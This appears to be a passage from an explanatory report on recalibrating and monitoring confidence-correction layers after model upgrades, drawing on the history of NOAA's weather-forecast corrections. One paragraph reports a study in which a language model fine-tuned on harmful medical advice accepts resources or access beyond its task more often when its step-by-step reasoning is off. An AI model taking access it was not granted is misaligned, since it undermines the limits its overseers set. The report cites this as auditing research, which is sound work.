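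An archive can be inconsistent even when the model stays fixed. NOAA's next set of reforecasts began in 1985 and used one version of its global ensemble throughout. But Hamill reported in 2017 that NOAA had changed the system that prepares the starting conditions in 2011 and several times afterwards, and that the forecasts' errors had changed substantially. Anyone who fitted a correction to the whole archive would have unknowingly mixed several kinds of error.

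AI weather models can produce reforecasts with far less computing. But because they learn from decades of past weather, a reforecast for a date in the training data may be more accurate than a real forecast would be, and a correction fitted to such dates would be too weak. A weather service can avoid this by using only dates after the training data end. However, if it extends the training data with every new version, each extension removes dates it could have used for the correction.

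### Answering the question bank again

The equivalent for a language model is to keep a bank of questions with known answers and have each new model answer them. The answer key corresponds to the weather observations, since it stays the same whichever model is tested.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reports how long this takes at a large scale. To train a confidence layer on the finished Qwen3-8B, the researchers had the model write 245,760 responses, eight each to 30,720 maths questions (some of them repeats). Generating the responses took 14.22 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, and fitting the layer took about 15 seconds.

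Most developers would need far fewer responses. At the same rate of 4.8 responses a second, generating 400 answers would take less than a minute and a half. With that many answers, the standard error of measured accuracy is 2 percentage points, as calculated earlier. A layer that uses the agreement among thirty answers to each question would need 12,000 responses to the same 400 questions, which would take about 42 minutes. Larger models, and models that reason at length, would take longer.

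Marking the new model's answers can take more work than generating them. A program can check a number or a multiple-choice letter against the key. If the answers are paragraphs, someone has to judge each one, and the marks for the old model's answers can't be reused because the new model writes different ones. At three minutes per answer, 400 answers would take a person 20 hours.

The bank also has to reproduce the conditions of actual use, because a different prompt, length limit or set of tools can change how often the model is right. In the same experiment, the researchers discarded every training response that reached the maximum length, which removed 31% of the 245,760 responses. The discarded responses probably came disproportionately from hard questions, so the layer may have trained on an easier set of questions than the model had attempted. In the tests, where the length limits were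 mostly higher, few responses were cut off, and the researchers kept those that were.

The bank is also less useful if the new model trained on some of the bank's questions. Suppose the model gives 95% confidence to every answer and is right 75% of the time on new questions, but it trained on 30% of the bank and gets all of those questions right. Its accuracy on the bank is 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%. The refitted layer would turn 95% into 82.5%, which is 7.5 points too high for the questions users ask. Collecting more answers per question wouldn't reveal the error. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the questions private and adding questions written after the model's training cutoff.

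### Refitting one or two numbers

With very few marked answers, a developer can keep the shape of the old correction and change only one or two numbers in it. The case for changing just one is simplest when the only thing that differs is how often the answers are right. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an answer is right = overall odds of a right answer × (chance of this score if right / chance of this score if wrong)

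If the fraction on the right stays the same, a change in overall accuracy multiplies the odds of every answer by the same factor. On the log-odds scale, this adds a constant:

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + logit(new accuracy) − logit(old accuracy)

Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The overall odds go from 1.5 to 4, so every answer's odds increase by a factor of 2.67:

| Old layer's probability | After the shift |
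|---|---|
| 30% | 53% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 95% | 98% |

Only the new accuracy needs to be measured. With 50 marked answers, its standard error is 5.7 points, and an error of that size would move the middle figure from 86% to 82% or 90%.

An algorithm called expectation maximisation can estimate the shift even without any marked answers. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests this on decision models, which choose from a list of options and return a probability for each without writing any text. The experiment changes how often each option is the right one, then uses the algorithm to correct the probabilities. The algorithm starts with a guess at the new frequencies, adjusts every probability to match, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats until the guess barely changes. It can only rescale probabilities, so an option that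 the model gave a probability of zero stays at zero, even if it is the right one.

That approach is risky after a model change because it depends entirely on the fraction in Bayes' rule staying the same. A new model might be no more accurate than the old one but give higher confidence scores. The higher scores would make the algorithm increase its estimate of how many answers are right, which would raise the probabilities further. Afrin and Shihab's proof shows that no general method can avoid this problem with unmarked answers alone, because they don't show how often answers with a given score are right.

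Platt scaling relaxes the assumption by fitting a second number, the slope, which can also correct scores that have become too extreme or too cautious. But each extra number adds estimation error. By a standard approximation, fitting k numbers to n marked answers raises the average cross-entropy on new answers by about k/(2n) above the lowest value achievable with those k numbers. For two numbers and 50 answers, that is 0.02.

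This can be compared with the cost of doing nothing. In the earlier example, an old temperature of 2.68 turned 95% into 75% for a new model that was right 95% of the time. The extra cross-entropy from that error is 0.144 per answer, seven times the cost of refitting. But if the new model's 95% answers had been right 80% of the time, the old layer's error would have cost only 0.007, and the developer would need more than 140 marked answers before refitting two numbers was likely to help. (The approximation is rough when there are only a few mistakes to learn from, and 50 answers at 95% accuracy contain two or three.)

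### The evidence for fifty labels

Several sources of varying quality suggest that about 50 labelled examples are enough to retrain the correction. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practical handbook on decision models, Roitman (2026) states that as few as 50 restore most of a model's calibration on a new kind of data. Roitman credits this finding to Li and Yang, under the title "Recalibrating decision models with fifty labels".

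The paper that Roitman's handbook refers to appears to be *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (Li and Yang, 2026), a work of mathematical theory. Neither its abstract nor its summary of results includes an experiment with fifty labels. Roitman also says, without citing a source, that 50 to 200 examples typically close 80–90% of the calibration gap. The handbook is therefore not good evidence for either number.

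Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *MedJev*, where they tested a decision model on hospital records. The model ranked patients well by their risk of dying in hospital, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its ECE was 0.286. Fitting a slope and a constant in log-odds to between 50 and 200 local records reduced the ECE to 0.007. The ranking stayed the same, as it must with a positive slope. On medical exam questions, the model's ECE was between 0.028 and 0.063 without local correction. This supports their view that the hospital predictions were poorly calibrated mainly because they didn't reflect how common deaths were in that hospital.

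A low ECE is easy to reach when the outcome is rare, so an ECE of 0.007 is less impressive than it sounds. Giving every patient the average risk would also bring the ECE close to zero. Rare outcomes also make small samples a particular problem. If 3% of patients die, a random sample of 50 has a 22% chance of containing no deaths. This test also changed the patient population while keeping the same model.

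The closest evidence on language models is the experiment with maths word problems described earlier, in which fifty marked answers gave a substantial improvement for corrections based on token probabilities. Afrin and Shihab's result for one model, with 16 marked answers, is further evidence that a small sample can fit a simple correction. None of these experiments refitted an old layer after an upgrade, but fitting a simple correction for a new model is the same problem, provided that the new model's scores still rank its answers well.

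Li and Yang study how to divide a small number of labels among many kinds of question. They assume that each kind needs its own non-decreasing correction curve, and that the curves resemble one another. Part of the unavoidable squared error is then, ignoring constant factors, the smaller of τ² and 1/n, where τ is the largest distance between any kind's curve and the common one, and n is the number of labels for each kind. This is the same choice as between d² and s²/n, except that the other kinds of question replace the old model. It makes sense to fit a separate adjustment for a kind of question only if it differs from the rest by more than the noise in its own labels.

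Their example has 300 kinds of question with 16 labels each. Ignoring constants, a curve fitted to one kind alone has a squared error of about 0.16. A common curve fitted to all 4,800 labels has an error of about 0.0035 in its shape, and adjusting its height for each kind adds at most about 0.06. They recommend deciding how large these adjustments may be from held-out labels pooled across all kinds. Deciding this for each kind from its own labels can be much worse when there are many kinds. After an upgrade, a company with 300 types of task could fit one curve to all its newly marked answers, then move it up or down for each type. MDL's pooled rain equations use a similar idea.

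Fifty marked answers are too few to retrain a layer that takes hidden states as input. CoCal's network for Qwen3-8B has nearly 17 million weights in its first hidden layer alone. If the new model is the old one with further training, a developer could keep the old network and convert the new hidden states for it, using the kind of linear map that restored the probes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. That map needs no marked answers. The developer could then use the fifty marked answers to set a slope and a constant for the network's output. No experiment described here has tested the two steps together.

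## Monitoring the correction after the switch

The developer puts a refitted layer into use based on a few hundred marked answers. After that, users ask new questions and the provider may change the model again, so the developer has to keep comparing the layer's probabilities with how often the answers are right.

### What to record and check

For each answer, the developer needs to record the exact model version, the raw signal, the corrected probability and the outcome. With the raw signal, the developer can try a different correction on old cases. The corrected probability isn't enough for this, because isotonic regression often turns several different raw scores into the same probability. It also helps to record the subject, the prompt and settings, the company that served the model, and who or what marked the answer.

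The most direct check is to group answers by corrected probability and compare each group's average probability with the share of its answers that were right. This should be repeated for each subject or type of question, because opposite errors cancel in a pooled score. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* describes a model that chooses from a list of options. Its expected calibration error (ECE) over 1,065 questions was only 0.073, but its average confidence was 22 points too high on questions with twelve options and 5 points too low on those with three to five. When each type of question counted equally, the average ECE was 0.143. Fitting a single temperature to all the questions raised the pooled ECE to 0.173, because the two types needed opposite corrections.

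The developer should also check that the corrected probabilities have a lower Brier score than the raw ones. In the earlier example, an old temperature turned 95% into 75% for a new model that was right 95% of the time. The raw Brier score there is 0.0475 and the corrected one is 0.0875, so the layer is doing harm, and 100 marked answers would usually be enough to show it. (AUROC would be the same for both.)

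An audit set is a second, fixed question bank that the developer never uses to refit the layer. The developer reruns it whenever the model, prompt or layer changes, and also on a schedule to catch unannounced changes. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends also testing each update on a fresh set, which can include kinds of question missing from the fixed one. A strange result may reveal a fault in the model itself, as MOS did with the snow-albedo error in 2001.

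The audit should cover every setting in use. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and tested how often the model turned down resources or access it didn't need for its task. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model did so about as often as a version trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 points less often. Kaplan measured behaviour, not confidence, but an audit run only with reasoning on could miss a change in confidence in the same way.

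### How many marked answers it takes

By the formula given earlier, if a model is right 75% of the time, its accuracy measured on 300 answers has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Comparing two versions combines the errors of two measurements. With 300 different questions for each version, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, and reducing it to 2.5 takes 600 answers from each.

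Comparing two versions takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because questions that both get right or both get wrong add almost no noise. Suppose that out of 300 questions, 21 went from right to wrong after an update and 18 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by 1 point, with a standard error of about √39/300, or 2.1 points. Testing each version on its own set of 600 questions would give a less precise estimate of the change.

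Accuracy estimates quickly become less precise as the answers are divided into smaller groups. With 300 answers in five equal confidence bands, the estimate for a band where 75% of answers are right has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. Dividing each band among five subjects leaves 12 answers per group and raises the standard error to 12.5 points. A developer with 300 marked answers can therefore check five bands or five subjects, but not all 25 combinations.

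ECE also comes out too high in small samples. It ignores the direction of each gap, so chance errors in different bands can't cancel. The average size of a chance error is about 0.8 standard errors, so if all five bands had a standard error of 5.6 points, a perfectly calibrated layer would have an average measured ECE of about 0.045.

The inflation of measured ECE in small samples matters most when the true error is small, as developers hope it will be after a correction. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured an average ECE of 0.263 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with 50 cases at a time and 0.240 with 500. The difference was modest because the model was badly calibrated. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the inflation was worse for better-calibrated models. With 200 cases, a measured ECE of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%,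 depending on how the scores were distributed.

A simulation can show how much of a measured ECE could be due to chance. The developer assumes the layer's probabilities are correct, draws a random outcome for each answer using that answer's probability, calculates the ECE, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the real ECE is below the 95th percentile of the simulated ones, it is compatible with perfect calibration. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a group of 25 yes-or-no questions had an ECE of 0.154, which could be due to chance because the 95th percentile was 0.195. The 270 questions with twelve options had an ECE of 0.225, which was too far above their 95th percentile of 0.036 to be explained by chance.

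### Checking again and again

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed for one use. If a developer applies it to each week's new answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even if nothing changes. Testing many groups at once has a similar effect. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, calculates a 40% chance of a false alarm from ten independent tests at 5%. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests solves this only if the developer knows that number in advance, which they don't when monitoring has no planned end.

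*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021), which includes an application to corrected weather forecasts, uses a method that works like a series of bets. Suppose the layer gives 75% to every answer and the tester suspects that 95% are right. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 for each right answer and by 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 for each wrong one. If the layer is correct, the average multiplier is

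0.75 × 1.27 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 1,

so the stake doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in twenty, however often the tester looks. If 95% of the answers really are right, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 21 answers. If 80% are right, even the best choice of bet takes about 430.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applies this idea to numerical forecasts and tests whether their calibration has changed. The monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of 10,000 simulated runs. In the other runs, it detected an abrupt change after 77 cases on average. ADWIN, an established detector, needed only 27 cases and raised fewer false alarms, but it has no guarantee for longer periods. Four other common detectors, at their default settings, raised false alarms in more than 90% of runs.

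Farran's monitor detects shifts in calibration, so it won't raise an alarm if the layer has been wrong by the same amount since monitoring began. To detect a shift caused by a model change, a developer would have to start the monitor before the switch, but a long stable record beforehand makes it slower to react. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the method of Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, is a better fit. The user specifies an error worth catching, as a shift or a stretch of the log-odds, the same two adjustments that Platt scaling makes. For each answer, the method takes the logarithm of the multiplier in the corresponding bet and adds it to a running total:

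new total = max(0, old total + ln(chance of the outcome with the error / chance without it))

In the 75-or-95 example, a right answer adds 0.24 to the total and a wrong one subtracts 1.61. The total never falls below zero, so a long good record can't offset a recent fault. The method raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, which it recalculates by simulation as cases arrive.

Franck and colleagues set the limit to allow one false alarm per 200 checks on average. In simulations with one case per check, the average gap between false alarms was about 230 checks. When the true odds were double those forecast, the alarm came after 37 cases on average. Operators of a real service would want fewer false alarms, which would mean slower detection. The simulated forecasts were also spread evenly from 0 to 1, whereas language models' confidences cluster near the top of that range. An answer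 given with 50% confidence provides about seven times as much information for detecting a doubling of the odds as one given with 95%.

After an alarm, one suggestion is to ask whether someone updated the model without recalibrating it, whether conditions have changed, and whether new kinds of cases have appeared. These questions matter because refitting the correction on recent data is quick but may only hide the cause.

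### Answers nobody checks

Monitoring a correction is much easier for weather services, because a station reports the actual temperature within hours, however confident the forecast was. Many of a language model's answers are never graded, and those that are tend to be the low-confidence ones.

Suppose a company sends answers below 80% confidence to a reviewer and publishes the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, 8,000 have confidence of at least 80%, and 95% of those are right. The other 2,000 go to reviewers, and 55% of those are right. Overall accuracy is 87%, but the reviewers' records give 55% because they don't cover the 8,000 answers that customers receive unchecked.

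The company can fix this by also checking a random 2% of the published answers, or 160 of them, and counting each as 50. If 152 of those are right, the estimated accuracy is (1,100 + 152 × 50)/10,000 = 87%. This works only if the company knows each answer's chance of selection, so it should record that too.

User complaints are worse, because an answer's chance of being marked then depends on whether it was right. If users report back on 20% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, a group of answers that is 95% right will look 66% right, and refitting the layer to those reports would lower a correct confidence of 95% to 66%. More reports wouldn't help, and the company couldn't reweight them without knowing the two reporting rates.

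Delay causes similar problems when mistakes take more or less time to confirm than right answers. One precaution is to group answers by the date the model gave them and compare groups only after equal waiting times. Late outcomes also complicate the betting test. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that simply multiplying the bets is not generally valid when forecasts look more than one period ahead. One fix restores the guarantee but makes the test much less likely to detect a real fault.

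Using another language model to mark every answer removes the gaps but adds that model's mistakes. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that even a marker with 95% accuracy can bias results badly if its errors are related to what is being studied. For example, suppose a tenth of the questions are about tax law, and the marker's only mistakes are marking wrong answers as correct on half of those. It is still 95% accurate overall, but measured accuracy on tax law is 50 points too high. The marker's version must also stay fixed, or a change in the marker will look like a change in the policy model.

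### Changes nobody announces

A provider can fine-tune a model, compress it or edit its hidden instructions without changing its name. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes by sending the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour for more than four months. They requested one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive days.

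They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 services. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. However, only 23% of the services they reached through one large marketplace returned token probabilities. The method also can't show whether a change affected calibration, so it is best used to trigger a run of the audit set.

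*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a more dramatic case. An agent chose among eleven prompting strategies, GPT-4o judged the resulting answers, and the agent shifted towards the strategies that won. Liu measured how strongly practice on one type of task changed the agent's preferences on another. Zero means no effect, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong. In May 2026, the average over eight runs was 1.18. In June, eight runs with the same procedure and the same dated model name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, all gave exactly zero. Liu calls a silent update the "only plausible explanation".

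The intermediary used for both sets of runs, api2d, may also plausibly have changed the model or the requests. On 27 June, Liu tried the same model name through a different service, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned. If OpenAI had updated the model, either it reversed the update within weeks or DMXAPI was serving the old version. The paper describes one DMXAPI run as a completed replication on the official interface, but says elsewhere that no official replication took place.

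The exact zeros are suspicious too. The formula gives zero if the agent's preferences never move, as would happen if the calls to GPT-4o were failing. In a separate GPT-4o test, Liu got zeros and excluded them as a data artefact. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in this snapshot on OpenAI's own service between June and December 2025, though that was before Liu's runs.

The results therefore show that something changed or broke between May and June, but not that OpenAI updated the model. A company with a correction layer would have had a problem either way, and a log containing only the model's name wouldn't have helped find the cause. Saved replies and a rerun directly with the provider would have ruled out several explanations.

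### Measuring the difference between versions

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for comparing versions, the share of requests whose outcome differs:

D = P(outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version)

The outcome here is what the whole system does with a request, such as answering it, abstaining or passing it to a person. Suppose both versions answer 800 of 1,000 requests and send 200 to a reviewer, but only 120 of those 200 are the same requests. The totals are unchanged, but 80 requests have moved in each direction, so D, the share of requests whose outcome changed, is 16%. D doesn't measure whether the changes were improvements, and it doesn't count an answer that changes from right to wrong if the system still publishes it.

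Some of that 16% may be randomness, so Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the same version answers everything twice. He cites an earlier comparison of ChatGPT versions in which repeated runs of the same version gave different answers in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7.0% for another. If repeating the old version gave a D of 7%, a D of 16% between versions would still suggest a real change, but a D of 8% wouldn't.

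When a comparison finds no clear change, Kaplan also reports how large a change could have gone unnoticed. This equivalence bound is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. In the earlier example with 300 shared questions, accuracy fell by 1 point with a standard error of 2.1. The 90% interval runs from −4.4 to +2.4 points, so the bound is ±4.4. The change is not significant, but the data are still compatible with a loss of more than 4 points. For an 80% chance of detection, a change must be about 2.8 standard errors, or almost 6 points here.

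### What to do while the correction is in doubt

Until new marks arrive, the developer can use the raw scores, restore the previous model or abstain more often. The costs depend on the price of a mistake and the price of a review. Suppose a wrong answer costs $40, a review costs $5 and reviewers catch every mistake. Publishing without review is then cheaper only if fewer than 12.5% of the answers are wrong. For 1,000 answers with a raw confidence of 95%, the costs are:

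| Choice | If 95% are right | If 75% are right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the raw scores and publish everything | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Abstain and send everything to review | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Using the new model's raw scores takes the least work if they are well calibrated, but does the most harm if they aren't. Raw scores also need new thresholds, because a cut-off chosen for corrected probabilities will let through far more answers when the raw scores are higher.

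Restoring the previous model and its correction layer brings back a matching pair, but gives up whatever the new model does better. It is possible only while the provider still offers the old version, and after an unannounced change there may be no old version to request. It also isn't always cheaper. If the old model's answers with 95% stated confidence were right 75% of the time, its correction layer would send all of them to review, which would cost the same $5,000.

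Abstaining more often limits the damage from wrong answers, but it leaves users to wait longer or do the work themselves. Abbas and colleagues add that reviewers have limited attention and tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, so they won't catch every mistake. Raising the threshold can also fail if the miscalibration differs between types of question. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a single cut-off meant to keep errors to 10% let the model answer only 6.9% of questions, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. With separate cut-offs for each type, still on the uncorrected scores, it answered 45.4% of questions and got 10.3% of those wrong. Refitting the probabilities did hardly better, at 46.3% and 10.5%. A developer with some marked answers of each type can therefore set temporary thresholds without needing accurate probabilities.

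When there are no marks yet, it is often best to start by reviewing every answer for a short period. In the example, reviewing the first 100 answers costs $500 and measures accuracy to within about 4 points (one standard error), which is easily enough to tell 75% from 95%. Because reviewers see every answer, whether confident or not, the marks also avoid the selection problem and can be used directly in a refit.

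## Rules for changing a model that others have corrected

Upgrading a weather model immediately helps people who use its raw forecasts, but people who use corrected forecasts may be worse off until someone refits the correction. MDL took two and a half years to do this after the NMM replaced the Eta. If a model changed every three years and every refit took that long, the correction equations would match the running model only one-sixth of the time.

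Modellers therefore want to launch improvements as soon as they are ready, while the people who maintain corrections want the model to stay the same. According to Antolik and Baker, forecasters want reliable statistical guidance based on the current models, and they want it reasonably soon after a major change. In 2001, NCEP launched its upgrade despite the cool bias MDL had found. The US National Weather Service has also tried several compromises, each of which had a drawback.

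### Freezing the old model

The service left one regional model, the Nested Grid Model (NGM), unchanged for years while it developed others. According to the National Weather Service's *Plan for Removal of NGM-LAMP* (2007), nobody had modified the model since 1991 or updated its MOS equations since 1995. The National Weather Service's *Proposed Termination of the NGM and Related NGM-Based Products* (2008) gives 1998 as the end of the model's development. By either account, the model did not change for at least the last decade that the equations were in use.

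This stability meant that NGM MOS gained nothing from newer modelling. By 2008 the NGM still ran twice a day and forecast 48 hours ahead, while the service's newer models ran at least four times a day and its global model, the GFS, forecast 384 hours ahead. The MOS equations could still correct the NGM's systematic errors, but they couldn't add physics or detail that the NGM lacked.

Freezing the model didn't end the maintenance work either. The LAMP program, which updates MOS forecasts with recent observations, ran on computers in the local forecast offices and took NGM MOS as its input. Whenever the offices' software changed, someone had to make sure LAMP still worked, which took staff away from other LAMP projects. The program could also fail because observations arrived late or someone deleted a file by mistake. MDL eventually moved LAMP to central computers and rebuilt it on MOS from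 the GFS. The new version covered about 1,500 stations, up from fewer than 1,000.

The rebuilt version left out forecasts of rainfall amounts and of three separate cloud layers. Too few stations reported rainfall amounts reliably enough to update those forecasts, and the cloud-layer forecasts had shown questionable skill. Anyone who had used these forecasts lost them, even though the new system was better in most other respects.

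The National Weather Service retired the NGM gradually. It proposed ending the model on 1 July 2008 and gave users ten weeks to comment. It announced its decision on 6 November, and in January it sent a reminder, *Technical Implementation Notice 09-04* (2009), with links to lists of replacement products. On 3 March 2009 it ended the model, its MOS and a trajectory model that depended on it. By then the MOS equations had gone about 14 years without an update.

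### Running the old model only for its correction

NCEP tried a more limited version of the same idea when it replaced the Eta model in 2006. It kept a 32-km version of the Eta running twice a day solely to supply inputs to the Eta MOS equations, and stopped giving users the Eta's raw output.

That made the MOS forecasts harder to judge. Suppose a model moves a cold front through a city six hours too early. The MOS temperatures will probably fall too early as well, but a forecaster who can see the model's map may spot the error and adjust for it. After June 2006, forecasters had maps from the NMM and MOS from the Eta, and couldn't check one against the other. Antolik and Baker call this less than ideal, and add that public comments had stressed the need for a replacement MOS before the service removed the Eta.

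The preserved model differed slightly from the one MDL had fitted its equations to, because it started each forecast from the new system's initial conditions. It also used computing time that NCEP wanted for other models. According to the National Weather Service's *Targeted Timeline for NAM MOS Deliverables* (2008), NCEP and MDL had agreed that the next central computer wouldn't run obsolete models, which would end the arrangement.

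In the same plan, MDL preferred to introduce new equations at the start of a warm or cool season, in April or October. The National Weather Service's *MOS Change Log* dates the replacement to 9 December 2008, ten weeks into the cool season. The new product, NAM MOS, was named after the North American Mesoscale system (NAM), in which the NMM ran. The plan also proposed refitting every NAM MOS product by 2010. The log's next NAM MOS entry is from January 2016, when MDL introduced guidance for thunderstorms, precipitation type and snowfall. If the log is complete, the less urgent equations arrived more than five years late, and the old Eta run gave MDL enough time to replace only the most important ones.

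### Releasing the model and correction together

The log also records a better arrangement, in which MDL introduced refitted MOS equations on 14 January 2015, the same day NCEP upgraded the GFS. The refitted warm-season equations followed on 24 March, a week before the warm season began, so users of the refitted equations didn't have to wait years for a correction that matched the model.

To do this, the statisticians need forecasts from the new model well before it goes live. The modellers have to provide a long parallel run or a set of reforecasts, and they may have to delay the launch if the equations aren't ready. Antolik and Baker suggested making reforecasts a routine part of each model upgrade, so that the computing they require would count as part of the upgrade too.

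The log is useful because it lists some changes to the models as well as changes to the equations. In September 2012, for example, the modellers corrected a cool and moist bias near the ground in the GFS's warm-season forecasts. A user whose MOS temperatures suddenly became warmer could find a likely cause in the log, even though MDL hadn't changed the temperature equations that day.

### Notice and comments at the end of NAM MOS

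NAM MOS lasted almost 18 years. In June 2025 the modellers proposed retiring the NAM, and in November MDL asked for comments on ending NAM MOS as well. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 25-73* (2025) explains that the MOS depended on the model's output, so all its products would have to end when the model did. MDL accepted comments until 22 December, suggested March 2026 as a possible end date and promised at least 30 days' notice.

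The termination date then moved several times. The National Weather Service's first notice, *Termination of the NAM, SREF, HREF, HiresW, and NAM MOS* (2026), set it for 31 August. On 6 July, the agency's *Service Change Notice 26-47 Updated* (2026) moved it to 6 October. The NAM's public archive page, *NOAA North American Mesoscale Forecast System (NAM)* (Registry of Open Data on AWS), later gave 14 October. The agency ended the NAM and its MOS on 3 November 2026, according to AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026). The NAM's replacement, the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), went live that day (NOAA, 2026).

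The delays gave users more time with the new model. In *RRFS and REFS Implementation* (2026), the National Weather Service promised live test forecasts from about 11 August, eight weeks before the October date. By 3 November the test period had grown to twelve weeks. The service also planned to postpone the switch if significant weather was likely that day, so that forecasters wouldn't have to learn a new model during a major storm. A company could likewise avoid switching language models at busy times, such as the week before a tax deadline.

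But the National Weather Service (2026) said in written answers to users that it had no plans for MOS-type data from the RRFS, so the test forecasts couldn't help anyone fit a correction to an RRFS MOS product. It had advised NAM MOS users to move to GFS MOS or to a newer product, the National Blend of Models.

Another user relied on particular NAM maps to forecast rain and didn't think the RRFS version was as good. The service replied that the RRFS's rain forecasts were better on average. That is relevant, but not decisive for a forecaster who has learned over many years when to distrust the NAM. This knowledge is also a kind of correction, and the forecaster will have to relearn it for the RRFS.

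The NAM would have been difficult to restore after its retirement. The service had offered the source code for the model and its MOS "as-is", with no technical support, and planned to remove it from public view once the model was retired, after which people would have to request it. They would also have needed a powerful computer and suitable starting conditions for every forecast.

### Products that depended on the correction

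Some of LAMP's hourly forecasts of convection, lightning and rain used NAM MOS as an input. MDL planned to use GFS MOS instead until it could recalibrate them. This plan also applied old equations to new input, but was probably safer than switching the raw model beneath a correction. If NAM MOS and GFS MOS are both well calibrated, a 40% chance of rain means the same thing in each. The two may give 40% on different days, or one may vary more from day to day, so LAMP still needs recalibrating, but it shouldn't start with a large bias.

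The same reasoning favours correction layers in general. A company that reviews every answer with a corrected confidence below 80% can keep that rule when the language model changes, as long as it refits the layer. If it had based the rule on the model's raw confidence, it would have to find and change every such rule.

Finding every dependent product is difficult, though. The NAM also supplied the coded text tables of winds and temperatures that pilots had used for decades. The tables for the mainland US, Alaska and Hawaii ended with the model. AIN quotes a post in which the service's Aviation Weather Center told users about the change and directed them to a graphical product. The July notice had listed the NAM's discontinued data in detail but didn't mention these tables, although the service may have announced their end separately.

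### Replacing single-model corrections with a blend

In April 2020, long before NAM MOS ended, the National Weather Service announced in *Service Change Notification 20-47A* that MDL had stopped active development of MOS-based guidance and was putting all its work into the National Blend, which combines forecasts from many models.

A blend reduces the effect of a change in any one model. With ten equally weighted models, a shift of 2°C in one moves the average by only 0.2°C. If all ten shift by about 2°C in independent directions, the average typically moves by 2/√10, or about 0.6°C. But if they all become 2°C warmer, so does the blend. The people who maintain the blend also have more changes to check. If each model changes once a year, they must check ten changes a year instead of one.

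The National Blend still used corrections to individual systems. In 2016, according to the National Weather Service's log, MDL produced new corrected ensemble forecasts for Hawaii as an input to the blend. If someone changes that ensemble, the corrections can become wrong, and the error may be harder to notice inside the blend.

The blend also adds software that can fail. In June 2026 the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-58* (2026) announced a fix for version 5.0. One error affected a measure of severe-weather risk, and another left a time step out of a text bulletin. In a third, the stored value of a wind threshold didn't exactly match what other programs expected, which could stop a file from being processed even if the wind forecast was right.

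The service issued the notice on 17 June and scheduled the fix for noon UTC the next day. Leaving known errors in place for another month would have been hard to justify. But a fix is a model change for anyone who has fitted a correction to the faulty output. If version 5.0 had made some risk score 10% too high, a user's correction might have lowered it by about the same amount. After the fix, that correction would make the score too low.

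### An AI weather model retrained with no warning in its notice

Users of NOAA's Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) had even less notice. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026) announced version 1.1 at 19:20 UTC on 27 July 2026, effective from that day's 12:00 forecast. The notice doesn't refer to an earlier one.

| Change | Time from notice to change |
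|---|---|
| End of the NGM and its MOS, 2009 | 117 days |
| End of NAM MOS, from the July 2026 update to the actual date | 120 days |
| National Blend 5.0 fix, 2026 | 19 hours |
| AIGFS 1.1, 2026 | None (issued seven hours after the first forecast's start time) |

The developers had retrained the model in ways that matter to a correction, although the version number suggests a small change. They replaced the error measure it was trained to minimise, fine-tuned it on four years of more recent atmospheric analyses, and trained it to build forecasts step by step out to 72 hours. One result was less blurring at longer ranges. A model trained to minimise squared error tends to average over possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes, so sharper forecasts will usually vary more from day to day.

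An old correction then makes the corrected forecasts vary too much. In the earlier temperature example, if retraining raised the forecasts' standard deviation from 4°C to 4.5°C, the old correction would stretch it to 5.6°C, above the true figure of 5°C. The corrected forecasts would get worse even though the raw ones had become more realistic.

The notices for AIGFS and the National Blend also contain the same standard warning that file formats and sizes may change, and the service promises to make "every attempt" to alert users beforehand. Such alerts help users keep their programs running, but a correction can still be wrong even if every file loads properly. People who maintain corrections need to know whether the average, spread or conditional accuracy of the forecasts has changed, preferably with a few months of old and new forecasts to compare.

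### What a pinned language model provides

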